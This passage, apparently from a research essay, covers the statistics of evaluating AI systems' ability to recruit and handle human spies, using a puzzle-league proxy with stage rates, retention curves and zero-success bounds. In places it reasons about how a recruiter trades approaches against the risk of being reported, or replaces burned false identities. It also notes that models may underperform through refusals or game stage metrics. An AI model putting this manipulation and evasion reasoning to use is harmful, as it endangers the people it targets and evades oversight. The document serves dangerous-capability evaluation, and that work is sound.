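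The human groups also need many recruiters. If each of 20 recruiters approached 50 players, and 2 percent of the variation in results came from differences between recruiters, the 1,000 players would provide only about as much information as 500 independent players. The AI system's players all meet the same model, so its result can be precise but still be a poor guide to how the next version will perform.

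Dropping the AI-only group and estimating its performance from how often the assisted humans overruled the AI's suggestions could save money, but a similar method has produced poor estimates. In tests of dangerous abilities by Phuong and colleagues (2024), the model proposed several next steps, and an expert chose the first one in the list that seemed to make progress. If the expert chose the *i*-th suggestion, the method multiplied the model's estimated chance of success by 1/(*i* × (*i* + 1)). Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the resulting estimates had little relation to how often the model succeeded alone and were always too low. The factor is one half even when the expert takes the first suggestion, so if a case officer sent ten messages exactly as the AI drafted them, the method would give the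 AI about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding alone.

### Why stage rates can't simply be multiplied

The AI system's results might break down like this for every 1,000 players.

| Outcome | Stage conversion rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the first message | 0.20 | 200 |
| Still writing after two weeks | 0.30 | 60 |
| Grants the small request | 0.40 | 24 |
| Agrees to send notes in secret | 0.10 | 2.4 |
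| Still sending them after four weeks | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The five rates multiply to 0.0012, or 1.2 people per 1,000, which is correct as long as each rate is measured only among people who passed the earlier stages. But measuring the late stages this way requires approaching a very large number of people. The recruiter would have to approach more than 4,000 players to make 100 pitches.

Testing each stage on a separate group requires far fewer volunteers for the same precision. To test the pitch, for example, an evaluator could introduce the recruiter to 400 new volunteers as an old friend and start from there. Højmark and colleagues show that splitting a task into stages almost always makes the estimate less noisy, and here the gain would be large. If 2,000 volunteers started from the first message, the standard error of the final rate would be about 65 percent of the rate itself. With 400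 volunteers in each of five separate tests, it would be about 21 percent.

The more precise answer may be wrong, because each stage changes who remains. Suppose 100 of 1,000 players resent their team and 900 are content. The small request succeeds with 80 percent of the resentful players and 10 percent of the content ones, so 170 people grant it. The pitch succeeds with 50 percent of resentful players and 1 percent of content ones. In a fresh sample of players who haven't faced the small request, 5.9 percent would accept the pitch. Multiplying that by the 17 percent who grant the small request predicts 10 recruits. But 80 of the 170 people who reach the pitch are resentful, so the recruiter gets about 41.

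The error can also go the other way. If the people who answer strangers are mostly bored and curious, they may enjoy the conversation and then refuse the pitch more often than a fresh sample would.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every stage. If one player in ten is desperate for money and will do anything, while the others will do nothing, two stages each have a 10 percent success rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1 percent, but 10 percent of players pass both stages, because the same players pass each one.

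They also warn that a prepared starting point may differ from the one a system would reach on its own. This seems especially serious for recruitment, since a volunteer whom the evaluator has introduced to an "old friend" has not had a month of conversations with him. The evaluator also can't copy a person partway through and restart from there, as they could with a simulated target. A reasonable compromise would be to take one large group through every stage and test extra volunteers on only the later stages. If the two groups gave clearly different rates at the pitch, the evaluator would know not to trust the results from the extra volunteers.

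### How long recruits stay

Players will agree at different times, so some will have had only three weeks to quit when the league ends. Counting those who haven't quit as quitters would understate how well the handler retains people, and leaving them out would discard useful data. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes each player for as long as the evaluator could observe them. Each time someone quits, it calculates the share of players under observation at that point who stayed, then multiplies these shares together.

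In this calculation for ten recruits, two run out of time between weeks 2 and 4, and a third does between weeks 4 and 8.

| Week | Under observation | Quit | Share who stay | Retention so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 64% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 48% |

Only three of the ten are known to be working after week 8, so a simple count would give 30 percent. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 48 percent assumes that players whose observation ended early would have behaved like the others. That is plausible for players who joined late, but it is a bad assumption for those the evaluator removed because they were distressed, since they may have been close to quitting or unusually attached to the handler. Players whom the organisers catch also need their own column, because they didn't choose to stop work.

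The area under the retention curve gives the average time served. In the example, agents serve an average of 6.4 of the first eight weeks, and any estimate beyond week eight is a guess.

Average service matters because it affects how many people are active at once. If a recruiter gains five people a week and each stays for ten weeks on average, then 5 × 10 = 50 are active at any time once numbers have settled. Doubling either the weekly intake or the average length of service would raise that to 100. The short persuasion experiments, however, measure nothing relevant to retention.

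Better retention may even be a safer way to grow than recruiting faster, because each extra approach reaches someone who might report it. At 2.4 agreements per 1,000 approaches, gaining five people a week takes about 2,100 approaches, and gaining ten takes about 4,200. Longer service needs no extra approaches, but it gives each person more time to make a mistake, and the group takes longer to build up.

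### What a test with no successes can rule out

An AI system that approaches 200 players and recruits none may still be able to recruit. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, provided there are more than 30 cases. For 200 players the upper limit is 1.5 percent, or 15 recruits per 1,000 approaches.

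The evaluator would need about 3/0.0012 = 2,500 players, with no successes among them, to rule out the example's rate of 0.0012. Few multi-week experiments on AI and trust have come close to that size.

An upper limit is a poor forecast, however. After 2,500 failures, multiplying the limit of 0.0012 by a million messages would give 1,200 spies, but the same results are compatible with none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend using earlier knowledge as well. If similar systems had recruited two people in 4,000 approaches and a new one recruited nobody in 500, pooling the results would give an estimate of 2/4,500, or about 0.0004. The rule of three, applied to the new system alone, gives an upper limit of 0.006. But pooling assumes that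 the new system is no better at recruiting than the old ones, and the evaluator is usually trying to find out whether that is true.

Testing the stages separately can support a stronger claim from fewer failures, if one is willing to make stronger assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages of a task. They asked how many further attempts a model could make before its chance of completing all four stages might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, the answer is only 10. (An attempt here is one try at one stage.)

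Recruiters probably fall somewhere between the two. A recruiter who frightens off a target has to start again with someone new, but one who is politely turned down by a friend can ask again next month. The reanalysis also assumes that the model can't skip a stage and that nothing it learns from a failure improves its chances. The second assumption could well be false for an AI system that remembers its failures.

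### What happens with more approaches

At the rates in the example, 1,000 approaches produce 1.2 lasting recruits on average and 10,000 produce 12. But if each approach also carries a 0.001 chance that someone reports it, the chance of at least one report in 1,000 approaches is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The chance of at least one lasting recruit is about 70 percent, but the chance of getting one without any report is about 26 percent. With 10,000 approaches, at least one report is almost certain.

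How much this matters depends on what happens after a report. If the first report ends the whole campaign, the AI system makes about 1,000 approaches on average before then and gains about 1.2 lasting recruits, however many messages it had planned to send. The best single measure is then lasting recruits per report, which would be 7 for the trained humans in the earlier table, 1.2 for the AI system and 0.12 for the offer of money. If the AI system loses only one false identity per report, it can create another and continue, so the total number of recruits matters more.

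These calculations assume that people respond independently, which is doubtful. Colleagues talk to each other, and one warning from a security officer can prompt a dozen reports. Suppose the 1,000 approaches go to ten workplaces with 100 staff each, and each workplace has a 1 percent chance of producing ten reports at once. The average is still one report per 1,000 approaches, but the chance of any report falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Successes can cluster too, as they did when the Israeli student brought in his girlfriend and a soldier. A test in a single puzzle league can't reveal much about clustering, so ten small leagues would be better than one large one.

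A test that approaches each person once can't show how many would agree if asked repeatedly. Suppose 10 percent agree when asked once. If everyone has the same 10 percent chance each time, ten attempts will recruit about 65 percent of them. If one person in ten always agrees and the rest never do, ten attempts will still recruit only 10 percent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) addresses a similar problem, predicting how a model behaves over a huge number of attempts from a small sample, and finds that the standard methods have statistical weaknesses, particularly when data are scarce. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about predicting the results of a campaign of a million messages from a test of a thousand.

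### What to disclose

The most important number to publish is how many people the recruiter approached, including those who never replied. The known spy cases lack this figure, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The evaluator should also publish the count at every stage, the definition of each stage and the date it set those definitions. If it could choose between "still writing after two weeks" and "still writing after three weeks" after seeing the results, it could make almost any system look better or worse.

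The evaluator should record why recruitment attempts fail as well as how often. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools cause more than half of the failures in many evaluations of AI systems. The paper also describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute underestimated models' hacking ability because the models sometimes refused outright or quietly stopped trying. If a recruiter loses a player because its messaging software crashed, the failure is not evidence about its social skill. If it declines to make the pitch, that is some evidence about its propensity to manipulate, but little about whether it could succeed. Both kinds of failure should be listed separately.

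METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends doing some basic work to bring out a model's abilities and then examining the failures that remain. The evaluator treats a failure differently if a little more work would probably fix it. A better memory tool might stop a model from forgetting a player's birthday, for example, but a little more work probably would not fix a failure to notice that a player is about to report the approach. METR also wants evaluators to use the final report to address any warning signs and confirm that the evaluation is valid.

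The report should also state how much compute the system may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit changes how capable a system appears. A recruiter with a high limit could write and compare many drafts before sending each message, so a result from a run with little compute could badly understate what a wealthy intelligence service would get. The report should include money spent on gifts and payments, and hours of human help, for the same reason.

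Some material may be worth keeping private. Gressel and colleagues withheld the source code for their AI partner to avoid helping criminals. An evaluator could likewise publish counts, definitions and scoring rules but show complete conversations only to trusted reviewers, though this makes the work harder to check. If a system recruited nobody, publishing the conversations would do little harm and would let readers judge whether the evaluator had really tried.

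### Objections to scoring by stage

The strongest evidence against scoring by stage comes from Højmark and colleagues. They gave models ten tasks, mostly involving search, coding or logic, and estimated the success rate on each task both from 100 complete runs and by multiplying the success rates for individual stages. When they counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every stage in order, the two estimates clearly disagreed on just one task. When they counted any run that reached the right answer, the stage method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5 percent confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks.

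The models had found routes that the researchers had not planned for, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the last, which should have favoured the stage method. Recruitment is much less orderly. Volunteers skip the development stage, friends recruit friends, and some people drift from an innocent job into espionage without anyone making a pitch. A stage score would miss much of this and so underestimate the ability, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating it.

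The evaluator can deal with much of this problem by scoring the outcome separately. In the puzzle league, that would mean counting every player who knowingly passed secret notes to the rival team, whatever route they took. The stage rates would then help explain that count.

Stage scores are easy to misread, even as explanations. Suppose one recruiter keeps chatting to half the players it meets and wins over 10 percent of those, while another keeps chatting to only 10 percent and wins over half, so both recruit 5 percent of everyone they meet. The first looks bad at pitching, but it may just have failed to drop players who were never going to agree. If developers rewarded a system for its success rate at the pitch, it could improve its score by pitching only to the easiest targets.

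Another valid objection is that an intelligence service usually wants a particular person, such as the engineer who can sign out the radar documents, and an average of 1.2 people per 1,000 puzzle players is poor evidence about whether a system could recruit him. Separate results for resentful, indebted or lonely players would only partly help. Experienced case officers could instead read the conversations and judge whether the system could recruit such a person. Their judgement would be useful, especially about handling. But SCSP and Kremidas-Courtney have already published opposite opinions on whether AI can do this work, and more opinions are unlikely to settle the question unless the experts make predictions that a test could prove wrong.

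Finally, the full design is slow and expensive. Paying 2,500 players $12 an hour for an hour a week over 12 weeks would cost $360,000, and their $40 stakes would add $100,000. This would cover only one of the four kinds of recruiter, and the developer might replace the model before the league ended. An evaluator could run the first few stages on every new model and the whole league only occasionally, but most models would then be released without being tested on handling.
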